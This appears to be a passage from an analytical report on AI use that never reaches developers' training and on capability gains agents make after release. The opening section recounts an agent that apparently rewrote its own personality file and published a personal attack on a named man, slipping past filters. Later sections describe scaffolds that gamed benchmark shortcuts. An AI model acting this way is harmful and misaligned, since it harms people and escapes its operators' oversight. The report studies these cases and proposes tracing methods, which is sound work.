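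Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human was pretending to be an agent at 5%. GitHub's public records give some support to the first explanation. According to Shambaugh, they show activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack published eight hours in. This is good evidence that software produced most of this activity, but the operator could still have given an instruction along the way.

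The best warning was probably in a file called SOUL.md, which described the agent's personality. The published version contained a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God", an instruction not to back down if it was right, and an invitation to edit the file. The operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared, so the agent may have written them itself. Comparing earlier and later versions might have shown its character changing, but the operator released only one.

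The companies behind the models had less reason to expect the attack. The agent was instructed to read the file at the start of each session, so they probably received its text. But the text contained no request to harm anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting around safeguards, and a developer would have needed to link requests across days to notice any edits. The developer whose model wrote the post could have caught it because the output was a personal attack on a named man, though it may have looked to a filter much like any other angry blog post. GitHub had the longest public record of the agent's behaviour, but Shambaugh's account mentions no earlier attack that would have stood out. The operator could read the file, the messages and the blog, but by their own account was not very attentive.

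This was a change in behaviour more than in ability, since models could already research a person and write a hostile post. But if the agent did rewrite its own instructions, the change came from a file outside the model's weights, and the developers of the models it used may have had no record of how that happened.

Tracing such an agent afterwards may be more practical than predicting what it will do. Chocron and colleagues propose planting a distinctive phrase, called a canary, in text the agent will read. An authorised investigator then asks model companies to search their logs for the phrase within a narrow period. Shambaugh could have put a made-up reference code in his GitHub reply, and if the agent had passed it to a hosted model, the company's logs would have led to an account. The method assumes that those logs exist and identify sessions. Anthropic's experience suggests this is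 optimistic for ordinary API traffic, though matching a single request would still identify the account. If there are several providers, the investigator would have to ask each one. If the agent had been using a model on its operator's own machine when it read the reply, no company would have had a log to search.

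## How much AI use never reaches the developer's training

Probably between 43% and 88% of AI use, measured in tokens, never becomes training data for the model's developer. The range is wide because most developers don't publish how their tokens divide between consumer apps and everything else. The share is much smaller when measured in users.

### A formula for the share

AI use reaches models through six main channels: consumer apps, business subscriptions, developers' own APIs, cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, open-weight models that a company hosts for others, and models on private machines. Each channel i has a share of all use, sᵢ, and a fraction eᵢ of that use is eligible for training by the model's developer. Then

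share outside the loop = 1 − Σ sᵢeᵢ.

If consumer apps made up half of all AI use, and 90% of that half but nothing else were eligible for training, then 55% of all use would be unavailable for training (1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55).

This is a minimum, because developers filter out many transcripts that they could use. Each developer also learns only from its own users. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) cites Comscore estimates that in June 2026 ChatGPT received 50% of US prompts across seven assistants and Gemini received 30%. Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels, but if its estimates are roughly right, even OpenAI does not receive about half of the prompts that American consumers send to these assistants.

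### Token volumes and revenue

Google publishes the most useful series of token counts. Its API processed 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 and nearly 32 billion a minute a year later, which is about 323 trillion a week. Most of this traffic comes from other companies' software, so little of it should be eligible for training.

Google's own products probably process even more tokens than its API. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* reports that total for all the company's AI products and interfaces in October 2025. The API, at 7 billion tokens a minute, accounted for about 300 trillion of those tokens, or 23%. The other 77% is a poor measure of what people asked for, because The Decoder argues that the total mostly reflects computing effort, and it may include text that nobody requested, such as AI summaries in search results. API use has more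 than quadrupled since then, so its share is probably higher now unless Google's own products have grown as fast.

The figure for Microsoft is only a lower bound. Tunguz, an investor, reports that the company had over 250 customers on course to process more than a trillion tokens each in a year. Together they would use at least 250 trillion tokens a year, or about 5 trillion a week. The true total could be many times higher, because this estimate leaves out smaller customers and counts only one trillion tokens for each large one.

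Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed more about revenue. Anthropic's prospectus shows revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% came from business customers who pay by usage. The remaining $3.22 billion came from subscriptions, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (极客公园, 2026), a Chinese analysis of the prospectus. Subscriptions include Team and Enterprise plans as well as personal ones, so consumers account for less than 20% of revenue.

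OpenAI depends more on consumers, but less than it used to. IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026) relays a CNBC report that consumers brought in about 60% of revenue at the start of 2026. By August, its finance chief had told shareholders that most revenue came from businesses. OpenAI had not expected business revenue to match consumer revenue until the end of the year.

### What OpenRouter's data can show

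OpenRouter, the service that passes requests on to many hosts, publishes the best data on open-weight models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that went through the service. Open-weight models' share of weekly tokens had grown to about a third by late 2025. In OpenRouter's sample of categorised prompts, programming was the largest category, followed closely by roleplay. Roleplay and storytelling made up more than half of open-weight use, so entertainment accounted for much of the growth in that use up to then.

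The open-weight share then rose quickly. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), which tracks the ten largest developers on OpenRouter, found that closed models had 60% of the market in March 2026 and open models had 60% by mid-June. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz attributed 69.1% of the tokens he could classify to open-weight models.

In OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* for the week to September 15, 2026, open-weight models also appear to account for most of the top ten models' use. The ten processed about 84 trillion tokens. The page does not mark which models have open weights, but only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash are clearly closed. If the other eight are all open, they account for 76% of those tokens. Tencent's Hy4 is the least certain because it was still a preview, and counting it as closed lowers the figure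 to 60%.

The kind of use may also have changed, since the apps that send OpenRouter the most tokens are now mostly agents. Hermes Agent, which keeps a memory across sessions and builds reusable skills from experience, sent about twice as many tokens as Claude Code, the next-largest app.

None of these figures is a share of all AI use. OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers who want to switch easily between models, and its data leaves out most of the market. The table shows how each omission would distort an estimate that treated OpenRouter as typical.

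| What OpenRouter leaves out | Open-weight share looks | Share outside the loop looks |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gemini and other consumer apps from closed-model developers | Too high | Too high, because these apps supply much of the training data |
| Direct and cloud contracts for closed models | Too high | Slightly too low, because almost none of this use is eligible |
| Open-weight developers' own apps and APIs | Too low | Probably too high, because some of these developers may train on the text |
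| Models on private machines | Too low | Too low |

The consumer apps and direct contracts are by far the largest omissions. Adding Google's API alone to OpenRouter's top ten would cut the open-weight share from 76% to 16%:

64.5 ÷ (84.3 + 322.6) ≈ 0.16.

Including OpenAI's and Anthropic's direct customers would lower the figure further, while including DeepSeek's own API and the Chinese cloud platforms would raise it. Tunguz also concludes that open models still account for only a fraction of all inference.

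When people use an open-weight model through OpenRouter, some of their requests go to the model's own developer, which may be allowed to train on them.

### Mozilla's survey and private machines

SlashData surveyed more than 950 developers for a 2026 report on open-source AI by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. It found that 79% used open models, but only 51% had deployed them in a finished product or working system, compared with 63% for closed models. SlashData attributed the gap more to missing infrastructure and support than to the quality of the models.

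At most 51% of these developers run open models in production on their own machines, because some of that 51% may pay a host to run them. The figure also gives each developer equal weight, so a firm with one small model counts as much as a firm with thousands of busy servers.

Mozilla also puts open models at roughly a third of "real-world AI usage", but this figure probably covers only use through OpenRouter. It matches OpenRouter's figure for late 2025, and NeuronFeed's summary of the report describes a third as the open-weight share of tokens at that time.

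Nobody has published a total for AI use on private machines. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post from the company Mozilla.ai, argues that OpenRouter's data understates the popularity of small models because it misses the ones that people run on their own computers for jobs such as translation and summarising. The post gives no figures for the volume of this use. Its argument is sound, although Mozilla.ai has an interest in it because the company offers a tool for tracking such use.

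A rough calculation suggests that laptops don't account for much AI use. The laptop described earlier could generate at most about 23 tokens a second. If 100 million people each ran one at that speed for an hour a day, they would generate 58 trillion tokens a week, or 18% of the traffic on Google's API. Google's figure probably also counts the text that models read, so the comparison is not exact. Far fewer than 100 million people are likely to run a model at home that much. Company servers could add much more, since a single server can answer many requests at once, but how much they add is unknown.

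### A low and a high scenario

The two scenarios below use tokens as the measure. The shares are assumptions, chosen to be roughly consistent with the evidence above.

| Channel | Low: share of tokens | Low: eligible | High: share of tokens | High: eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer apps | 60% | 90% | 15% | 70% |
| Business subscriptions | 8% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Direct API | 14% | 5% | 25% | 0% |
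| Cloud platforms | 10% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Hosted open-weight models | 6% | 40% | 15% | 10% |
| Private machines | 2% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| **Outside the loop** | **43%** | | **88%** | |

In the low scenario, the eligible use adds up to

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.05 + 0.06 × 0.40 = 0.571,

which leaves 43% outside the loop. In the high scenario it is 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.12, which leaves 88%.

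The low scenario assumes the whole market looks somewhat like Google in 2025, when the company's own products accounted for most of its tokens. The high scenario assumes it looks more like Anthropic, where consumers bring in less than a fifth of revenue. For consumer apps, 90% eligibility means that one person in ten opts out. The 70% figure allows for heavier users opting out more often, as programmers seem to. The 5% for direct APIs covers business customers who opt in, and is probably too high. The eligible fractions for hosted open-weight models are guesses about how often the model's own developer hosts it and is allowed to train on the text.

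The consumer share matters most. In the low scenario, lowering it from 60% to 15% and scaling up the other channels in proportion raises the share of use that never reaches the developer's training from 43% to 80%. Lowering consumer eligibility from 90% to 70% raises it only to 55%. Increasing the private-machine share of tokens from 2% to 10%, and shrinking the other channels to make room, raises it to 48%. The open-weight share has little effect on the total because open-weight use would most likely displace business use of closed models, which already doesn't reach training.

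The share of AI use that never reaches training seems more likely to be above 50% than below it. Business use has been growing faster than consumer use at OpenAI, and the low scenario holds only if consumer apps process one and a half times as many tokens as all other channels combined. That might still be true at Google. Anthropic's consumer share is probably far lower, although fixed-price plans make revenue an imperfect guide to token use. A programmer who runs Claude Code all day on a personal plan can use many more tokens than the subscription fee suggests, and those sessions may be eligible for training.

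### Tokens, users, revenue and tasks

Counting users gives a much lower figure. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in late September 2026, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), and the Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in the same quarter. If 90% of all users had only personal accounts and 90% of those left training on, developers could train on use by 81% of users but not by the other 19%. But this method counts someone who asks for one recipe a week the same as an engineer who runs agents all day. It also leaves out people who use a model without an account with its developer, such as the customers of an airline whose chatbot runs on GPT.

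Revenue gives a higher figure, at least for Anthropic. Even if all of its subscription revenue came from consumers and 90% of their use was eligible, 82% of revenue would come from use outside the loop:

1 − 0.198 × 0.90 ≈ 0.82.

This assumes that hardly any business customers opt in to training. The same calculation for OpenAI gives 46% at the start of 2026, when consumers brought in 60% of revenue, and more than 55% once business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue.

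Measuring use by revenue gives little weight to free users, whose transcripts are often eligible for training, and to cheap open-weight models. Mozilla reports that open models account for a third of use but only 4% of revenue. If both figures described the same market, closed models would earn about 12 times as much per unit of use. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) reports a similar gap in prices, with tokens from premium developers costing 10 to 30 times as much. Developers earn nothing from models run on private machines, however much people use them.

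Counting tasks instead of tokens can almost reverse the result. Suppose people have 1,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each in a consumer app, while companies run ten agent tasks of a million tokens each through an API. The consumer app then has 99% of the tasks but only 17% of the tokens. If 90% of consumer use is eligible for training and no API use is, 11% of tasks are ineligible, compared with 85% of tokens.

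Neither count is obviously right. An agent task might replace a week of skilled work, so treating it as equal to a question about dinner understates what the developer misses. Token counts err in the other direction, because agents often send the same history again with each request. An agent that makes 50 requests, each adding 2,000 tokens to the one before, ends with a transcript of 100,000 tokens. But the model has processed

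2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000

tokens, about 25 times as many. If a developer's published total includes this repeated text, it exaggerates how much distinct material the agents produced.

For the dispute about capability growth, counting tokens is probably still more useful than counting users or tasks. An agent that works for hours has more opportunity to build tools and take useful notes than a chatbot answering one question, and a token count gives its work more weight. Heavy use is also concentrated among relatively few people. According to 极客公园, the top 5% of Claude Enterprise users who use Claude Code spend about 20 times as much as the average Enterprise user who doesn't. If these people's agents became much more capable through better tools or notes, a count of users would barely reflect the change.

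### How much of this use is unobserved

Much of the AI use that never reaches the developer's training still passes through the developer's systems. The use that the developer cannot observe consists mainly of models run on private machines and open-weight models run on other companies' servers.

In the low scenario, private machines account for 2% of tokens and open-weight models on other companies' servers for about 3.6%, so roughly 6% of use is unobserved. In the high scenario, the figures are 10% and 13.5%, or about 24% in total. These estimates count all hosted open-weight use that isn't eligible for training as use on other companies' servers. That makes them slightly too high, because some developers, such as Moonshot AI, host their own API without training on the requests.

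Cloud platforms are harder to classify. On Bedrock, the developer of a closed model cannot read the prompts, but Google can examine requests to Gemini on its own cloud where its contracts allow. Counting all cloud use as unobserved would raise the two figures to 16% and 49%. 极客公园 reports that about 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. Some of those customers may use Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the data itself, so the share of use Anthropic cannot see is probably smaller.

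## What AI systems gain after release when nothing is sent back

More than half of AI use probably never reaches the developer's training, but this matters to the dispute about capability growth only if AI systems improve during that use. A deployment-time capability gain is an improvement in an AI system's abilities after release that does not come from the developer updating its weights. Since 2025, researchers have produced many such gains in the laboratory, and some agents have more than doubled their scores with the same weights. Most of the gains were narrow, though, and many levelled off.

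### Elicitation, accumulation and spread

AI systems can improve during deployment in three ways: elicitation, accumulation and spread. Elicitation draws out an ability the model already had, for example by giving it more attempts or a clearer instruction. The deployment overhang that Anthropic infers from Claude Code is ability that elicitation could still draw out. Accumulation happens when a system keeps notes, skills or code from its work and uses them to do later work better. Spread happens when one deployment benefits from what another has accumulated.

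An agent that scores higher after a month may have learned something, or it may only be making more attempts. To find out which, someone has to test several versions of it on new tasks. Suppose the wholesaler's invoice agent has worked for a month when a second wholesaler installs a fresh copy. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Version tested on new invoice problems | Solved |
|---|---|
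| Fresh agent | 40% |
| Fresh agent with the same computing budget, free to write notes but with no results from past work | 52% |
| Experienced agent with its saved files | 70% |
| Fresh agent at the second wholesaler, with the first one's files | 61% |

Elicitation accounts for 12 points here and accumulation for 18. If the second wholesaler's agent would also have scored 52% on computing alone, spread accounts for 9 points, half of what the first agent had accumulated. Experiments most often leave out the 52% row. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) suggest a control of this kind in *Agent Plasticity* but did not run one. Someone also has to check that the saved files contain methods and not answers to the test.

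### How an agent builds a playbook

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe a method, ACE, that stores lessons in a text "playbook" the model reads before each task. They tested it mainly on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to complete tasks in simulated apps such as email. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 did all the work, so no stronger model could pass on its knowledge. The method works as follows:

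1. The model attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt and marks which entries helped or misled it.
2. In a separate call, the model reads the record of the attempt, including any errors from running the code, and works out what went right or wrong. It can refine this analysis up to five times.
3. In a third call, the model turns the lesson into short entries. One might warn, for example, that a contacts app returns only 20 names at a time.
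4. An ordinary program adds the entries to the playbook, updates a count of how often each has helped or harmed, and removes near-duplicates.
5. The next task starts with the new playbook.

The fourth step protects the playbook from the model's own editing. In an earlier method, the model rewrote all its notes each time, and in a single step they shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved without notes.

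ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.4% with access to correct answers for the training tasks, and to 57.2% without them. Filling the prompt with worked examples raised the score only to 46.0%. Building ACE's playbook took 357 attempts and about 2.6 hours. A company could do all of this on its own servers without sending any transcripts to DeepSeek.

The method needs some sign of whether an attempt worked. AppWorld provides one because the code either runs or fails. On a financial labelling benchmark, where the agent got no feedback on whether its labels were right, learning on the job lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. Many private deployments are more like the labelling benchmark, because the outcome of the work becomes known late or never.

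### Learning to play chess with fixed weights

Singh and colleagues tested newer models over more rounds. Each agent played chess against Stockfish, a strong chess program that the researchers had weakened. An agent kept only a folder of its own tools, strategies and notes from one game to the next. After every 16 training games, the same model studied the results and revised the folder. Agents also used each version of the folder in 12 test games that the model never studied.

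After 20 rounds of this, Singh and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5's test score rose from 37.5% to an average of 73.3% over the last five rounds. Claude Opus 5 went from 25.0% to 66.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from almost zero to 36.9%. The starting scores have a standard error of up to 14 points because each comes from only 12 games, but the gains are too large to be mostly luck. Fable also improved at Go on a small board, from 20% to 80%.

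Several other models hardly improved. GPT-5.6 Luna saved files and then ignored them on about 98% of the chess moves where they were relevant.

One Fable agent wrote its own chess engine, a program that looks ahead to choose moves, and repaired it after particular failures, such as adding a search for ways out of check after a mistake exposed its king. The model could presumably have written an engine on the first day, so part of this gain is probably elicitation of ability it already had. The repairs are better evidence of accumulation. Singh and colleagues say that their design cannot separate the value of experience from that of the extra computing.

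The cost of learning was modest. Across chess, Go and the board game Hex, the researchers estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 points per $1,000 of learning cost and Fable gained 57. At those rates, a 10-point gain cost about $34 for Sol and $175 for Fable. Both models are closed, so the requests passed through their developers' systems, but the method does not require developers to train on those requests.

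### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite its own scaffold. The first agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring ones that scored well and had few descendants. A separate model diagnosed a weakness from the agent's failed attempts, and the agent changed its own code to fix it. The new version joined the archive if it could still edit code.

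On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Some changes improved the agent's tools, such as letting it edit a few lines of a file instead of replacing the whole file. Others used more computing, for example by making several attempts and having a model choose the best. The team's baselines do not include the original agent with an equal budget, so the 30-point gain mixes elicitation with accumulation. The final agent was about as good as the best verified human-designed open-source agent, so much of the gain was catching up with human engineers.

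A company could do the same without sending anything back, but it would need a large supply of graded tasks. The diagnosing model was also given the benchmark's hidden tests, though the researchers found no sign that agents had memorised them.

### How much of the gain is real

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, ran the comparison with an equal budget on later methods. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.) They split each gain into three parts:

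gain = extra computing + overfitting + remainder

The part of the new scaffold's gain that comes from extra computing is how much the original scaffold improves when given the same computing budget. The part that comes from overfitting is how much the new scaffold's score drops when the researchers disable shortcuts that work only because of how the benchmark was built. The rest is an upper limit on general improvement, because the researchers may have missed some shortcuts.

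The team tested 25 combinations of model, benchmark and method, and 21 showed a significant gain on the practice tasks. On average, overfitting explained 54% of the gain and extra computing 14%, which leaves at most 32% for general improvement. In one simulation of household chores, the scaffold for a very small model reached 100% by becoming a 503-line program that never called the model. On a mathematics test, 21 of 35 practice questions had the same correct option, which said that another option was true but a stronger result could be proved. All three methods found this pattern.

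Testing on new tasks does not always expose such shortcuts, because the new tasks may have the same flaw. The mathematics shortcut also worked on the final test, where one small model correctly answered all 53 questions that had the special option but only 31% of the others.

Programming gains held up better. For one mid-sized Qwen model, 94% of a 33-point gain on SWE-bench Verified remained after both checks. But when Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve its own scaffold on the same benchmark, it gained nothing. The large gains in this literature therefore come disproportionately from small models, crude starting scaffolds and flawed benchmarks, so they are a poor guide to how much a strong model in a good scaffold would gain.

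### Skills that one person writes and others use

A skill is a folder of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts or examples. Because these are ordinary files, people can copy them between agents. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks, with and without skills that people had written for those types of task. The average pass rate was 33.9% without the skills and 50.5% with them.

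The gain was 28.8 points in natural science and 11.6 in software engineering. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with specialised procedures that are rare in a model's training data. Scores fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because a skill prescribed a method that was too elaborate.

These gains came from spreading expertise that originated outside the deployment. When three of the SkillsBench agents had to write their own skills before starting, they confidently included some wrong information and scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills at all. The chess and AppWorld agents wrote their notes after seeing how their attempts had gone, which helps explain why their results seem to conflict with this one.

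Li and colleagues counted about 2 million publicly available skills in spring 2026, including some duplicates, up from about 37,000 in January. The benefit of this growth is unclear. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that most evidence comes from skills someone picked for the task, whereas a deployed agent must choose from whatever is installed. More skills are not always better, as tasks with four or more gained 10 points and tasks with two or three gained 19. Results from different papers are also hard to combine. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that scores from different versions of SkillsBench are not directly comparable.

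Agents can also share skills automatically. *SkillClaw* (2026) describes a system that pools records of many people's OpenClaw sessions and has an agent revise a shared set of skills. Many users together may provide enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a fix for a local quirk, which one user rarely can. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) adds that SkillClaw tests each change in users' environments before distributing it. Transcripts leave the user's machine, but they go to whoever runs the pool, who need not be the model's developer.

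### The same model in different scaffolds

Three models in SkillsBench ran in two scaffolds each. One was OpenHands, which is open source and works with many models, and the other was the model developer's own product.

| Model | Scaffold | Without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% |
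| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% |

The choice of scaffold changed scores by 1 to 5 points without skills, and by 8 points each for Gemini and Claude with skills. For those two models, the scaffold mattered mainly because it affected how well they used the saved material.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, estimated how much of the variation in agents' ability comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. The full SWE-bench Verified leaderboard is a poor basis for this because 93 of its 111 models appear in only one scaffold. Among the 35 entries where models and scaffolds overlap, the model accounted for 81% of the variation, the scaffold for 14%, and the particular pairing for 5%, though the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a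 benchmark of command-line tasks, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

Other comparisons make scaffolds look more important. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a leaderboard where six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a standard scaffold, while switching scaffolds changed one model's score by more than that. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's score on simulated customer service ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 depending on the scaffold, though on only 15 tasks.

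These findings are compatible, because the model's share depends on how different the models are. Bulut's overlapping SWE-bench entries had a variance of 5.11 between models, 0.85 between scaffolds and 0.31 between pairings. If the models had been much closer in ability, with a variance of 0.5, their share would have been

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.85 + 0.31) ≈ 30%

and the scaffolds' share about 51%. A company choosing among this year's best models may therefore gain more from improving its scaffold than from switching models, even though most progress over several years has come from better models. Even among similar models, though, the effect can be small. In a test of three open-weight models in three scaffolds, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 2.7% of the variation in results to the model and 0.3% to the scaffold, with far more due to which task the agent had to do.

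### Whether the gains compound

A gain compounds if it makes the next gain larger or easier. The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some evidence of this. Its best score on SWE-bench Verified was 50% when each improved agent modified itself, but 39% when the original agent made all the changes. The improved agents seem to have been better at making further improvements. However, the self-modifying run cost more than twice as much, so the extra spending may explain part of the difference.

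Most of the other learning curves flatten. In the chess experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol reached its best score in round 12 of 20 and Claude Opus 4.8 in round 5. Repeating the same training tasks several times added only 2.6 points to ACE's score on AppWorld. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) reports that some systems for improving code stalled once their search strategy stopped producing useful ideas. A system that could revise its own strategy kept improving, but in its second hundred rounds it cut the running time by only 1.5%, from 1,138 to 1,121 cycles.

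*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that a model's fixed weights limit what any scaffold it can build will achieve, but acknowledges that nobody has run the decisive experiment. The limit may also be high, because a model can write a chess engine that plays much better than the model does unaided. The paper does not establish how far such gains can go.

Accumulated material can also do harm. Claude Opus 5 improved substantially at Go, then lost much of the gain when it introduced an error into one of its tools in the last round. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) found that earlier abilities declined by as much as 34.7% just because the scaffold around the model had grown. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that agents often propose better updates than the ones they keep, so better selection of updates could raise some of these plateaus without new training.

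### Whether the gains carry over to other tasks and models

Gains carry over best to similar tasks. The best agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent developed on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent showed only a small gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. In chess, agents generally improved less, or less consistently, against stronger opponents than against opponents at the training level. None of these experiments found that practice in one field made an agent better in an unrelated one.

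Moving a scaffold to a different model has less predictable effects. The scaffold developed on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%, but the one developed on Polyglot raised two other models' scores by only about one point. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a software security scaffold built for Muse-Glimmer-30B raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 points but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 12.2. Each model gained most from a scaffold built for it.

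Weak models often gain the most from a good scaffold that someone else provides. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), a scaffold developed with a Qwen model raised that model's score from 29.2% to 78.0%, and raised the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 84.4% to 93.6%. Gemini started with a higher score, so it had less room to improve.

The pattern reverses when models have to improve their own scaffolds. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) found that the stronger model in each family gained more. GPT-5.6 Luna's first changes lowered its average score by 9.2 points. Its scaffold was deleting information the model needed, and Luna wrongly treated the longer runs that followed as needless repetition and deleted even more. How much an agent learns after release therefore depends heavily on its training.

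Companies replace models often, so it matters how much of a scaffold remains useful after several replacements. *DarwinX* (2026) moved one scaffold from a GPT model to a Claude model, but states that usefulness over several replacements has not been measured.

### Fine-tuning open-weight models

When an outside company fine-tunes an open-weight model, the weights do change, but the original developer isn't involved. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning with scaffold improvement on the same travel-planning tasks. They first had a separate model, Kimi K3, improve the scaffold around two small Qwen models. They then trained each Qwen model on its own best attempts, 82 for the smaller and 98 for the larger, using LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

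The table gives scores out of 1 on 72 tasks not used in training. It uses the better of two LoRA versions for each model, which makes fine-tuning look slightly better than it is. The researchers treat differences below 0.035 as noise.

| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and scaffold | 0.164 | 0.323 |
| Improved scaffold only | 0.297 | 0.442 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.290 | 0.454 |
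| Both | 0.379 | 0.449 |

Fine-tuning alone improved performance about as much as the better scaffold did. The two gains partly added up for the smaller model but not for the larger one. As a check, Tian and colleagues also trained on attempts with shuffled answers. This made the model worse than the original, so the content of the attempts mattered.

The experiment also suggests why scaffold gains level off. The better scaffold stopped the smaller model from repeating itself, and the model delivered a plan on 90% of the new tasks, up from 55%. But the scaffold hardly improved the plans themselves. Fine-tuning reduced bad plans more, at least in the larger model, where they fell from about a quarter of attempts to one in twenty.

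Fine-tuning did not help everywhere. On a web-browsing benchmark, changing the scaffold to show the model two pages of history instead of one improved results, and fine-tuning added nothing further. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) trained two other Qwen models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, over ten rounds. They improved unevenly in two simulated environments and hardly at all at answering questions by search. Repeated updates can also damage what a model learned earlier. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* describes this in SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training data.

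The weights that LoRA adds generally won't fit a new model with a different structure, so a company that upgrades to one has to train again on its saved attempts. Because training shaped these gains, they are weaker evidence of abilities that no training process shaped than notes or tools are.

### Comparison with new model releases

A few experiments allow a direct comparison between gains with fixed weights and the gain from moving to a newer model. The table's third column compares the models before any learning or added skills. The Terminal-Bench figures come from *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), and those for NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, come from Singh and colleagues.

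| Benchmark | Gain with fixed weights | Gain from a newer model |
|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | MiniMax M2.7 with skills: +16.8 points | M2.7 to M3: +11.6 points |
| SkillsBench | Claude Opus 4.7 with skills: +11.1 points | Opus 4.7 to 4.8: +3.6 points |
| NetHack | Opus 5 after 40 rounds: from about 1,500 to 1,900 | Opus 5 to 5.5: from about 1,500 to 2,000 |
| NetHack | Opus 5.5 after 40 rounds: from about 2,000 to 6,000 | No later model tested |
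| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Changed scaffold: −1.5 to +2.3 points | GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol: +1.5 points |

On SkillsBench, adding skills improved scores more than upgrading from Opus 4.7 to 4.8, although that upgrade was a small one. On NetHack, Opus 5 with forty rounds of experience scored only about as well as Opus 5.5 with none, but Opus 5.5 then tripled its own score as it gained experience. Five other models in the NetHack test, including Opus 5, showed no statistically reliable improvement, so the ability to learn from experience may have become much stronger with one release.

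These comparisons favour fixed-weight gains in one respect, because a skill for analysing river data helps with that task, whereas a new model is usually better at many tasks. Developers also keep releasing new models, and the gains from these can add to those from skills. MiniMax M3 gained 23.3 points from skills, more than its predecessor did.

### What a field study would need to measure

All of these are laboratory results, and no published study appears to have measured how capabilities grow across private deployments. The figures could be too high, because researchers provide graded tasks and clear feedback, and papers about failed methods are less likely to appear. They could also be too low, because a real agent may work for a year instead of a few days, with staff correcting it and colleagues passing on useful files.

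A field study could recruit, say, 40 companies that let their agents keep notes and tools. It could follow the method in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, whose benchmark freezes an agent's saved files at intervals and tests each version on new tasks. Each company would freeze a copy of its agent's files every month for a year, test each copy on 100 tasks inside its own systems, and share only the scores. Half the tasks would resemble the company's work and half would come from unrelated fields, to show whether any gains were general.

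Every month the company would run five versions with the same tasks and computing budget:

- a fresh agent with no saved files;
- a fresh agent that can write notes but has no experience to draw on;
- the current agent with its files;
- a fresh agent with files from another company that had agreed to share them;
- a newer model with the current files.

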